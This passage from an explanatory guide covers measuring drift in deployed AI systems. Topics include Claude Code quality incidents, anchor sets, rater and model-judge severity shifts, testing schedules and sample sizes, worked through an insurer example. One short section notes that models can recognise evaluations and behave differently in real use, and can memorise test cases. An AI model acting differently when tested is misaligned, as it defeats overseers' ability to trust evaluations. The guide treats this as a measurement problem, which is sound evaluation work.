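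The first fault shows why average quality is a poor way to detect faults. It misrouted 0.8% of requests, so even if every misrouted answer had been useless, average quality would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. A random sample of 500 answers would have contained about four misrouted ones. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. Monitoring teams should therefore count affected users as well as failed requests. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live service.

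In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Code. This time the company traced the decline to three changes in the product and found no fault in the models or the API that the product is built on.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A second change, on 26 March, introduced a memory fault that lasted until 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited final answers to 100 words and the text between the agent's actions to 25. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports a 3% drop in performance for two models in tests.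 Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

InfoQ (2026) lists three reasons why internal checks had missed all this. Staff used different builds of the product from customers, the memory fault appeared only in sessions that had stood idle, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop. Small test sets often miss drops of that size. If an agent passes 80% of 200 tasks, chance alone can easily move the score by five points. Anthropic said more staff would use the public version and it would run a broader set of tests for every change to the system prompt.

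Both reports are the provider's own account, but in both the company acknowledges that users noticed the problem before its tests detected it. A rise in complaints doesn't prove a decline, however. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes research by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng on 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The trend held across languages and levels of difficulty. First-time voters were also harsher than those a year earlier, which suggests that expectations had risen generally. Complaints are a good reason to run a test on fixed cases, but whether the service got worse should be judged from the results.

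### Agents over months and within one run

An agent can change over calendar time for all the reasons above. In an outside audit of Claude Code, which InfoQ summarises, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the actions by which the agent reads files, edits them or runs programs. She found that the agent had moved from studying the code first towards editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's report confirms only part of her account, but the reported symptoms are consistent. Her method can reveal a change in how an agent works before anyone has judged the finished product. Release records alone are not enough to detect such changes, since Zhang and Esposito found that the reliability of a job-interviewing agent also changed materially between logged releases.

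Memory makes an agent's changes over time harder to test. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see which would still work for agents that help commanders direct forces. They argue that an agent that retains information is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Test evidence can therefore go out of date without any update to the agent. They based their argument on a review of methods and illustrative scenarios, and did not measure how quickly agents drift.

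Suppose an agent handles the insurer's claims and keeps notes on them. Each month, staff could measure how the notes affect its accuracy by giving it the same test claims twice, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of its current notes. If it handles 90% correctly with an empty memory and 84% with the notes, and repeated runs give similar results, the notes are lowering its accuracy.

An agent's behavior can also change within a single run. Richard and colleagues say that testers should judge an agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of tool use, memory and delegation, because each output becomes the input to the next step. Variation across these steps can differ from the variation testers have measured for a single output.

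Long runs can fail more often even when the agent does not get worse during the run. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error. It will complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks, although its error rate is the same at every step. Drift within a run means that the error rate per step rises. If it were 1% in the first 50 steps and 3% in the last 50, the agent would complete only 13% of hundred-step tasks.

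A tester has to record errors by their position in the run to distinguish the two. Later steps may also be harder. The tester can check this by giving a fresh agent the same steps and a correct summary of the work so far. If the fresh agent makes fewer errors, the long history is probably harming the original agent.

A memory fault in Claude Code made the agent's performance decline within a session. Anthropic had meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour, but the software cleared it at every later turn as well. According to the report, as quoted by Mint, the agent carried on "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The case shows how a run can deteriorate, but not how fast long runs normally decline, because a software fault caused it. A test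 suite that opens a new session for every case would never have triggered the fault. To catch it, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour, resume it and then score several more turns.

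## What should be measured each time, and how is the measurement held constant?

A test can detect only the faults that its cases trigger, as the memory fault in Claude Code showed, so the choice of cases comes first. A repeated test needs an anchor set, a set of cases that the tester reuses unchanged in every wave. It also needs a live sample, a random sample of real cases the system has handled, which people or a model then score.

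### Fixed cases and current cases

Suppose the insurer picks 400 past claims as its anchor set. The system sorts 360 of them correctly at release and 352 in the next wave, because 12 claims have gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The claims are the same, so a different mix of claims can't explain the drop. Reusing them also makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of the error that chance causes, is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with about 2.2 if the insurer drew a new random 400 each time.

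An anchor set becomes outdated. If the insurer chose its 400 claims in a calm summer, they include few of the home claims that arrive in a stormy season. The stored answers can also become wrong. After the new policy terms on water leaks take effect, the system still scores 90% against answers based on the old terms.

The insurer's live sample is the 50 random claims that staff check each day. Staff apply the current policy terms, so they would quickly notice the problem with water leaks. However, a live sample's score also changes with the mix of cases, as it did when the stormy season lowered accuracy from 90% to 87%.

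The insurer can correct for this by calculating accuracy separately for each kind of claim and weighting the results by each kind's share of claims in the baseline period. The corrected score is 0.7 × 93% (motor) + 0.3 × 83% (home) = 90%, so the change in mix accounts for the whole drop.

This correction works only for characteristics that someone recorded. Zhang and Esposito studied a voice-and-video agent that conducts live job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. The recordings' data did not identify the job or the candidate. The firm's separate job records show that software roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but only 44% for jobs posted in August. Zhang and Esposito therefore could not rule out that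 some of the change in scores came from a change in the candidates.

With both sets of cases, the insurer can narrow down why a score has fallen. If the live score falls while the anchor score holds, the claims or the rules have probably changed. If both fall, the likely cause is a change in the system or in how staff score it. If only the anchor score falls, the system may have got worse at claims that are now rare but could return next season.

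### When the system knows the test

An anchor set also loses its value if the system learns the answers. The insurer might retrain its sorting model on all past claims and forget to leave out the 400 in the anchor set. If the model is rented, the insurer sends the cases to the provider in every wave, and the provider could train on them unless the contract forbids it.

Cases from public sources carry a further risk, because newer models may have been trained on them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) asked successive versions of openly available models to identify research proposals drawn from machine-learning conferences. Qwen 3.5 identified 12% and Qwen 3.6 identified 29%. Zhang and Yang call this their weakest finding, and a model may sometimes infer a title it has never seen. Asking a model whether it recognises a case doesn't work, because in 36% of cases Gemma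 3 answered yes but could not then identify the proposal.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, checked for leaks in another way, by asking each model to continue a published essay from its first 150 words and comparing the result with the real text. Newly generated essays served as a control. None of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection looked suspicious, but the method detects only near-verbatim memorization.

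The insurer can do better by keeping a reserve of unused claims from the same period. If the anchor score later rises to 95% while the reserve score is still 90%, the system has probably learned the anchor cases.

A model that doesn't know the answers may still recognise that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected an evaluation, and note that this raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. The insurer can reduce this risk by sending anchor cases through the same software as real claims, in the same format and at ordinary times, and tagging them in its own records so that nobody pays them. The live sample provides a check because it comes from the model's real work.

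### Building a baseline

The insurer's sorting model always gives the same answer for the same claim, but the rented language model that drafts letters typically produces different outputs even when the input is identical. The insurer therefore has to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed before it can call a score unusual.

Suppose the insurer has a separate anchor set of 200 cases for letters, and counts a letter as correct if it contains all the required facts. Staff run the set ten times over two weeks. The average score is 92.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. A later score of 91% would be unremarkable, but 88% would be 4.5 standard deviations below the average. If the insurer averages three runs in each wave, the standard deviation of that average is about 0.6 points.

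Testers should spread the baseline runs over different days and hours, because some faults affect only certain servers or busy periods. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could be almost twice as large. It also helps to keep the result for each case. When a letter is wrong in three new runs out of three, that is a much stronger sign of change if it was correct in all ten baseline runs than if it was correct in only five.

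Richard and colleagues concluded that current methods cannot support broad claims about how an agent will behave once deployed. They consider some narrower claims achievable if methods mature, such as a measured range of variation between runs.

In a live sample, chance also determines which cases staff check, and repeated runs can't remove that source of error. In the interviewing study, reviewers flagged a critical failure for serious problems such as a lost session or sound that fell permanently out of sync with the picture. The last batch contained only 35 recordings and no critical failures, and the firm's summary showed the rate as zero. Zhang and Esposito estimated a rate of 2.5% for the previous batch. At that rate, a batch of 35 would contain no critical failures about 41% of the time.

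The insurer should count each kind of error separately, because one overall score can hide a change that matters. Of the 100 claims its system missorts each day, the system might pay 30 that staff should have examined and send 70 to staff unnecessarily. If those numbers swap, accuracy is still 90%, but the insurer pays more than twice as many claims that staff should have examined.

The same applies to types of case. The new terms on water leaks lower overall accuracy by only 6.4 points, but accuracy on water-leak claims falls from 90% to 10%. A live sample of 50 claims a day contains about four water-leak claims, so after ten days staff would expect about 36 errors in 40 of these claims, compared with 4 under the old terms.

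*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports the same effect in a simulation in which quality fell mildly on one of several topics. A monitor that tracked the average across topics never detected the fall at any of three sampling rates, but one that measured each topic separately detected it at all three.

Measuring more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nine independent measures each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 37%. The interviewing study scored nine areas, such as response delay and conversation structure. Five showed a trend at the usual 5% level, but only conversation structure passed the strictest correction for testing nine at once. The share of interviews with a fault in that area fell from 63% to 23%. The insurer should choose its groups before it sees any results and set a stricter limit for each one.

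A scoring form should include an overall judgement as well as a detailed checklist, because the checklist can leave something out. When the interviewing firm tried changes on a separate channel before release, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the checklist scores barely moved.

**Limits.** Besides its 85% limit for harm, the insurer needs a limit for unusual results, based on normal variation, such as three standard deviations below the baseline. A score between the two limits is a reason to investigate, but does not yet require the insurer to take the system out of use. The insurer should set both limits before the first wave, because managers who choose them after seeing a bad result can always find a reason to call it normal.

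### Replacing anchor cases

When anchor cases go stale, the insurer should run the old and new sets together for a few waves before switching, with everything else kept the same, because the new cases may be harder. Suppose the letters score 92.5% on the old set and 88.5% on the new one. The new set is then four points harder for this model. If the letters later score 87% on the new set, that corresponds to 91% on the old one.

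With three runs of each set, normal variation between runs gives the four-point difference used in this conversion a standard error of about 0.8 points. After four such replacements, the combined standard error is about 1.6 points, enough to hide a slow decline. The difference can also change when the system is updated. If the new set contains more home claims than the old one, an update that improves only letters about home claims will raise the new score more than the old score.

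Replacing a quarter of the cases at a time is safer, since the insurer can still compare the other three-quarters directly with earlier waves. The insurer should not replace cases in the same wave as it changes the model, the prompt or the scorer, because it could not tell the effects apart.

Sometimes a case is still useful and only its correct answer has changed, as with water leaks. Staff can then correct the stored answer and rescore the system's outputs from earlier waves. If the rescored results are level over time, only the rule has changed, not the system. Rescoring requires the insurer to store every output as well as its score.

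### When the reviewers change

The interviewing study shows how much a change of reviewers can distort a trend. One person, reviewer A, scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. Zhang and Esposito combined the nine areas into an index and described each score as a sum:

score = system state + rater severity + noise

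The system state is how reliable the agent was in that batch. Rater severity is how far one reviewer's scores lie above or below another's for equally good work, so a strict reviewer has a negative value. Noise covers everything else, including how difficult a particular interview was. It follows that the average score can change when the agent does not:

change in average score = change in system state + sum over raters of (change in the rater's share of cases × rater severity) + noise

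Reviewer B scored 0.79 standard deviations below reviewer A on the same batches. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%.

Between 9 May and 10 August, reviewer B's share of the scoring rose from zero to 43%, which lowered the average score by about a third of a standard deviation (0.43 × −0.79 = −0.34). The agent improved by 0.48 over the same period, but the raw average rose by only 0.13, which matches the sum of the two effects apart from rounding. Over the five months of the study, the raw averages showed almost no improvement, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjustment for the reviewers, the trend was 0.102, with a standard error of 0.021.

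Subtracting a fixed amount from each reviewer's scores would not have made them comparable, because the gap between reviewers varied by criterion. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than reviewer A on response delay but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. On critical failures B was more lenient, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches. The two agreed on whether the picture had frozen but not on whether a pause was too long. Reviewers would probably score more consistently if they had to record whether the agent took more than three seconds to reply, rather than whether it was slow.

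#### Overlapping raters

Zhang and Esposito recommend that two raters score part of every batch, and that at least one rater stay the same across all batches. Both raters see the agent in the same state within a batch, so the difference between their average scores estimates the difference in their severity. The change in one rater's scores between two batches estimates how the agent changed. If the insurer's stricter staff take over in May with no overlap, nobody can separate their severity from a real decline in the agent.

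The method depends on several assumptions:

- **Fair allocation.** Neither rater receives harder cases than the other within a batch. Random allocation achieves this on average. If both raters score the same cases, the comparison no longer depends on it.
- **Comparable batches.** The mix of interviews doesn't change between batches. The job records suggest that this was only partly true.
- **Constant severity.** Each rater stays equally strict from batch to batch. Reviewer B was stricter than A in all nine batches that they shared, but the gap varied between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations, more than chance would explain. The adjustment is therefore good enough for a trend over months but not for the exact level of one batch.
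- **No shared drift.** If both raters slowly become more lenient, the agent appears to improve.

Reviewer A worked throughout, so A's scores need no correction for a change of reviewer and can be used to check the adjustment. They rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, close to the adjusted estimate of 0.102. A may also have become more lenient, which this check would not detect.

To detect shared drift, the insurer can mix some claims from earlier waves into the current ones without telling staff which is which. If staff score the old claims higher than they did before, their standards have changed.

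### A new model judge is a new rater

Many teams use a language model to score the outputs of another system, because it is cheaper than paying people. Such a model judge has a severity of its own, and a new version can have a different one. Sunkavalli measured this with 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. Twelve models scored every essay three times. Five pairs of models allowed a comparison between an older and a newer version:

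| Older and newer judge | Change in average score for the same essays |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, then 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, then 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite, then Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, then Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions even between successive versions of Sonnet. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two cohorts of equal ability would have recorded a 133-point drop.

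Checking how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores is a common way to validate the judge, but it would have missed this. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve models, even though their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Correlation measures how similarly two scorers rank essays, so it doesn't change if one of them takes 100 points off every essay.

Sunkavalli worked alone, and used only one hosting platform, so the changes may partly reflect the software that ran the models. But the result is consistent with *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), which compared successive judges on four datasets and found that scores can change while the answers stay the same. Among the upgrades tested between neighbouring models, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size brought a robust gain in accuracy.

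#### Changes that one correction cannot repair

If a new judge scores every answer ten points lower, the team can add ten points back, but Zhang and Yang found that the change is often more complicated. They gave a fixed pool of research proposals to older and newer versions of three openly available models.

The newer Qwen was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than its predecessor. Zhang and Yang could correct this average shift, but not most of the changes on individual proposals. The newer Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction can fix both changes.

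The newer Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still listed defects and wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. Of the proposals in its top 30%, 59% were not in the older version's top 30%. But the older version's rankings also changed when it scored the same pool twice, and the switch to the newer version accounts for only 14 of those 59 percentage points.

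Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 scores before a team adopts a new judge, with a different response to each problem:

1. If more than half of the answers get the same score, or the judge barely separates good from bad, don't use it.
2. If the new judge changes the order of the answers more than a repeat run of either version does, keep the old judge or rescore the earlier answers with the new one.
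3. If the order holds but more than 10% of answers cross the pass mark, adjust the new scores with the help of cases that both versions have scored.

They chose these limits after seeing much of their data, so the rule's success on the first three pairs is only weak evidence that it works. They then applied it unchanged to two more pairs. For the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the rule required an adjustment. With that adjustment, disagreement about which proposals passed fell from 33% to 19% on a larger set, so the adjusted scores were still far from interchangeable.

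#### Telling judge drift from system drift

When a judge's scores fall, either the system or the judge may have changed. To check the judge, Li proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a reference set of old outputs that people have already scored. These outputs never change, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human scores by more than chance allows, the judge has changed. Li calls this an anchor set, but unlike the one described above, it tests the judge rather than the system.

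Li tested this method on two public datasets of scored answers and summaries, in simulated streams of 1,200 items. To imitate an unannounced update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. With 200 reference outputs and one rescored after every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 reference outputs and one rescored after every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

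A small reference set can also lead a team to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system. When Li made the judge artificially stricter, the smaller set was so slow to reveal the change that the system was wrongly blamed in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other.

Changing the judge's instructions affects scores in a similar way to changing the model. Li told the same model to mark more strictly, and its scores fell on eight of nine criteria, by 0.04 to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale. The scoring prompt and settings therefore need to stay fixed, along with the model version.

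If the judge and the system both change, Li's rule attributes the drift to the judge alone. The team must therefore measure the system again after correcting the judge, or it may miss a real decline.

The reference set must be large enough to detect the smallest change that matters. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays with both versions would detect four of the five changes in the table at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus would take about 100 essays. Adjusting each version's scores using 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point fall on average, but a single adjustment could still be off by about 13 points.

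Individual scores can still be inaccurate after adjustment. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 for the strictest of the cheaper judges, and 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of it after adjustment, down from 57% before. Averaging several scores from the same judge makes the result more stable but no closer to the human score.

These experiments compared different versions, different instructions or repeated scores from one version. None followed one named judge for many months, so they can't show how often a hosted judge changes without notice. If the insurer runs an openly available model on its own computers, a provider can't silently update it, but the insurer must still control its own software.

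If the judge is a hosted model, the insurer should use a fixed, dated version where the provider allows it and rescore the reference set in every wave. It should also start running the successor alongside the old version early, because the old version may disappear. Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli midway through the study. After changing judges, the insurer can rescore its stored letters with the new version and compare all waves on one scale. Sunkavalli's 110,571 model calls cost about $460. At that price, rescoring 10,000 letters would cost about $42, though longer letters or detailed explanations would cost more.

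## How long should a test run, and how often should it be repeated?

There is no agreed standard for how often to test a deployed system. Participants in the NIST workshops asked what the right cadence is, whether tests should follow a schedule or respond to particular events, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues list these as open questions and add two from the literature: what should trigger a new evaluation, and whether a team can stop evaluating a model once more powerful ones are in use. They write that long-term tracking is burdensome because it can require extra logging and a longer observation period.

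One interval is unlikely to suit every system, but a team can set its own schedule if it knows how long it takes to get the correct answers for checking outputs, how quickly the system tends to change, how large a drop in performance matters, and how much each round of testing costs.

### The parts of a schedule

A faulty release can do damage within hours, while a change in the customer base may take a year to matter. The insurer therefore needs several kinds of wave:

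| Part | When | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive period | First 90 days after release | Looks at the 50 hand-checked claims every day and adds them up every week |
| Routine cycle | Every two weeks for claims, every seven weeks for letters | Compares about 700 hand-checked claims, or 400 scored letters, with the baseline |
| Deeper review | Once a year | Compares each month with the same month a year earlier, examines each kind of claim, and replaces stale anchor cases |
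| Event wave | Before and after a release; after a vendor update, a move to a new site or an incident | Runs the anchor set and any cases that the event makes relevant |

Staff time is the main constraint, because people have to score new claims and letters. The sorting model gives the same answer to the same claim every time, so the insurer could rerun its anchor claims every night at almost no cost.

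True outcomes take 60 days to arrive, so a 90-day intensive period includes about a month of claims with known outcomes. Until the first outcomes arrive, the insurer relies on checking claims by hand. One day's 50 checked claims can reveal only a gross failure, because the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 4.2 percentage points. A week's 350 claims reduce the standard error to 1.6 points.

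The effects of a release can take weeks to appear. The job-interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied received a large update on 12 April 2026. Its overall reliability score improved, but its estimated rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in late March to a peak of 6.3% around 9 May. A test that ended a week after the update would have missed the peak. The update may not have caused the whole rise, since the mix of candidates was changing and a fault in the recording software may have produced some of the apparent failures.

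**Event waves.** Each kind of event calls for a slightly different test:

- **Release.** The insurer runs the anchor set just before and just after the change, so that little else has time to change in between.
- **Vendor update.** If the vendor announces the update, the insurer runs the old and new versions side by side while both are available. Only the routine cycle can catch an unannounced one.
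- **New site.** The old baseline does not apply, so the insurer builds a new one from the site's own cases.
- **Incident.** Staff first test cases like the one that failed. After the repair they run the whole anchor set, because a repair can break something else.

Richard and colleagues suggest two further rules. The first is to decide, for each declared update, which earlier test results remain valid. The second, modelled on aviation and nuclear power, requires new approval when an agent's behaviour changes markedly, even without a declared update.

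The insurer should keep event waves out of its routine trend, because incident waves fall in bad weeks.

### How long the whole test should last

A test should cover at least one full seasonal cycle of the task, which for the insurer is a year. To tell a bad January from a lasting decline, the insurer also needs a second January, for a total of 13 months of claims. The outcomes of the last claims will be known 60 days later, so the first complete comparison is possible after about 15 months.

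How long a test should run also depends on the slowest change worth catching. Suppose accuracy falls by half a point a month, and the insurer checks 686 claims in each monthly wave. After six waves, the standard error of the estimated monthly trend is about 0.27 points, so a fall of half a point is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. After twelve waves, the standard error is about 0.10 points, so the same fall is about five standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. Doubling the duration makes the estimate of a steady trend almost three times as precise, because there are more waves and they cover a longer period.

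A team that waits a long time for outcomes may be tempted to test only once a year, but this would be slow for a live system because a fault that began in January would continue until at least the following year. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses yearly windows to compare policies on old records. It scores each window after its outcomes are known. The operator then retrains the model, recalibrates its predicted risks, does both or does nothing, and the decision takes effect in the next window. The comparison is fair because no decision uses information from the future.

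Monitoring should continue after the first 15 months for as long as the system handles real cases, even if a more powerful model comes on the market. After retiring the system, the insurer should still wait 60 days for the outcomes of the last claims.

### How often to repeat a wave

Frequent waves cost money, and rare ones leave a team acting on outdated results. Zhang and Esposito turn this trade-off into a formula for the average cost per week:

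cost per week = c/h + k × (P + qh/2)

Here h is the number of weeks between waves and c is the cost of one wave. P is the uncertainty, expressed as a variance, about the system's true performance just after a wave. The drift variance q is how much this uncertainty grows each week. The loss weight k is the weekly cost of each unit of uncertainty.

The formula follows from three steps:

1. A wave that costs c every h weeks costs c/h a week.
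2. The uncertainty is P just after a wave and P + qh just before the next. It grows at a constant rate, so its average is P + qh/2.
3. A longer interval lowers the first cost and raises the second. If P hardly depends on h, the total is lowest where c/h² = kq/2, which gives h = √(2c/(kq)).

Suppose staff score 400 recent letters in each wave at $5 a letter, so c is $2,000. The share of correct letters typically moves by 1 point in a week, so q is 1 squared point. The insurer estimates that k is $40, so being wrong about that share by 5 points costs 40 × 25 = $1,000 a week. The best interval is √(4,000/40) = 10 weeks.

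Small changes in the interval have little effect on the total cost. With 92.5% of letters correct, P is about 1.7 squared points, and the total cost is $469 a week for a ten-week interval and $569, about a fifth more, for five or twenty weeks. Because of the square root, drift that is four times as fast only halves the best interval. A rough estimate of k is therefore good enough to choose between weekly, monthly and quarterly waves.

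The insurer can estimate q from its own scores. If waves four weeks apart usually differ by 2.7 points, the variance of that difference is 7.3. Sampling error accounts for 3.5 of it (1.73 for each wave), and the remaining 3.8 accumulated over four weeks, so q is about 1. The estimate requires a dozen or more waves and is rough even then.

The short formula works when sampling error is small compared with the drift between waves. When it is large, P depends on the interval, and Zhang and Esposito give a fuller expression:

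P = (√((qh)² + 4qhR) − qh)/2

R is the sampling variance of one wave. The fuller formula, which includes R, shortens the best interval only from 10 weeks to 9.8 for waves of 400 letters, but from 3.5 weeks to 2.2 for waves of 50. The smaller waves are also cheaper, at about $339 a week, as long as a wave has no fixed cost and the insurer combines each result with earlier ones, since 50 letters give little information by themselves.

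The idea comes from factory quality control. Zhang and Esposito trace it to Acheson Duncan's 1956 paper on the economic design of control charts. A control chart plots measurements from a production line against fixed limits, and an engineer investigates when a point falls outside them. More frequent sampling catches faults sooner but costs more. Zhang and Esposito adapted this reasoning from processes that go out of order suddenly to ones that drift.

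#### How long one result stays useful

The same quantities show when a result becomes too old to rely on. If D is the size of a change that matters, the uncertainty reaches that size after

(D² − P)/q weeks

For the interviewing agent, Zhang and Esposito set D at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change in the reliability score they saw around an update. They estimated q only from movement that the change log did not explain, because the firm can plan a wave around each update it knows about. That movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 in a week. This gave a horizon of about five weeks, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks. The range is wide because 14 batches are too few to estimate precisely how fast a system drifts.

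A more serious problem is that the formula assumes small, steady changes, but the agent's score changed in a few jumps. One came around the April update, one in late May with nothing in the log to explain it, and one around two updates in late July. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for those jumps, they estimated the remaining drift at zero, although the data were also consistent with a substantial amount.

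A test result can stay accurate for months and then suddenly become wrong, so five weeks is not a fixed limit on how long a result stays valid. The rate of critical failures changed more gradually, so a single limit would not suit both measures.

A similar calculation works for steps. Suppose the letters have about one hidden fault a year, each fault costs $4,500 a week until someone finds it, and the next wave always finds it. A fault starts on average halfway between two waves, so it lasts h/2 weeks on average. The expected cost of faults is therefore 4,500/52 × h/2 a week. With each wave costing $2,000, the best interval is √(2 × 2,000 × 52/4,500), or 6.8 weeks. The insurer can't be sure whether its letters will drift or change in steps, so seven weeks is a safer choice than ten.

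Scoring adds to the delay. In the interviewing study, reviewers took about seven days after the interviews to finish half of a batch. A fault that began just after a fortnightly batch could therefore go unnoticed for three weeks or more.

Frequent waves are also of little use if nobody can act on them. Zhang and Esposito show that a wave has no value if the firm would make the same repairs whatever the results. Their firm received findings every fortnight but changed the production agent only three times in five months. The log doesn't show whether engineers were short of time or the firm preferred to bundle its changes. Before it pays for weekly waves, the insurer should check that staff can take over the letters or go back to an earlier version within days.

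#### When in the week to test

The time of day could also affect a hosted model, for example if its provider saves computing power when servers are busy. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, put one physics question to a dated snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. The 6,930 answers showed no upward or downward trend. Tschisgale and Wulff also report daily and weekly cycles, which they say account for 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages.

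The study's own figures make the cycles doubtful. The score of a single answer had a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone would give averages of ten answers a standard deviation of about 0.082. The reported size of the cycles and their share of the variation imply that the actual figure was about 0.083, so the time of day would explain almost none of the variation. The analysis also checked about 87 possible cycle lengths, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. Chance alone would produce about four positives, and the study found six.

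Their advice to spread runs evenly over one or more whole weeks is still sensible, because it takes little extra effort. A team should also use the same times in every wave. Otherwise, a change in test time from Sunday night to Monday morning could look like drift.

### How many cases a wave needs

A wave must be large enough to detect the smallest fall that matters. For the insurer, that is a fall from 90% to 85%. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting rises as well as falls, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If each wave uses a new random sample of claims, the number needed in each is

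n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.8416 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

where a is 0.90, b is 0.85 and m is their average, 0.875. The numbers 1.96 and 0.8416 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The result is about 686 claims in the baseline and 686 in the later wave. At 50 hand checks a day, that takes two weeks, which is why the routine cycle for claims can't usefully be shorter.

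Detecting smaller falls requires far more cases. The insurer would need about 2,500 claims per wave to detect a fall from 90% to 87.5%, and about 14,750 to detect a fall to 89%.

If the baseline contains many thousands of claims, its own sampling error is negligible, and a later wave needs only about 316 claims to detect the fall to 85%. The insurer runs the baseline once but repeats the later waves, so extra claims are most valuable in the baseline.

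#### Why anchor cases go further

An anchor set can detect the same fall with fewer cases. Suppose that between two waves 8% of the anchor claims change from right to wrong and 3% change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 5 points, as before, but 343 claims are enough to detect it.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain the difference. They developed a test for whether a language model has got worse after engineers make it cheaper to run. When both waves use the same cases, only those whose result flips carry information about the change. For one case, the variance of the difference is

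share that flips − (share that gets worse − share that gets better)²

In the example, the variance is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075. For two separate samples, it is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2175, about twice as large, so they need about twice as many cases.

The advantage depends on how many cases flip:

| Cases in the two waves | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Cases needed per wave |
|---|---|---|---|
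| Different | – | – | 686 |
| Same | 6% | 1% | 218 |
| Same | 8% | 3% | 343 |
| Same | 13% | 8% | 657 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 85% in every row. In the last row, so many cases flip in both directions that the anchor set has almost no advantage. This can easily happen with a language model. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests it processes at the same time, even at settings meant to remove randomness. The insurer can reduce these flips by running each anchor letter several times and averaging the results. The sorting model has no random variation, so a single flipped claim proves that something in the system has changed.

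Testing only for falls, as Kübler and colleagues do, would take about 270 anchor claims instead of 343. The insurer may still want to detect rises, since a sudden improvement on the anchor set could mean that the system has learned the answers.

They also recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip, because those add cost but no information. Doing this cut one large benchmark almost in half and kept most of the cases that flipped. The advice suits their problem, where an altered model is tested on the same questions with the same correct answers. It is riskier when testing for drift in a deployed system. Water-leak claims were easy for the insurer's system until the policy terms changed, and a tester who had removed the easy cases would have had no cases left that could reveal the problem. A shortened set also no longer measures ordinary accuracy.

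#### Subgroups and rare failures

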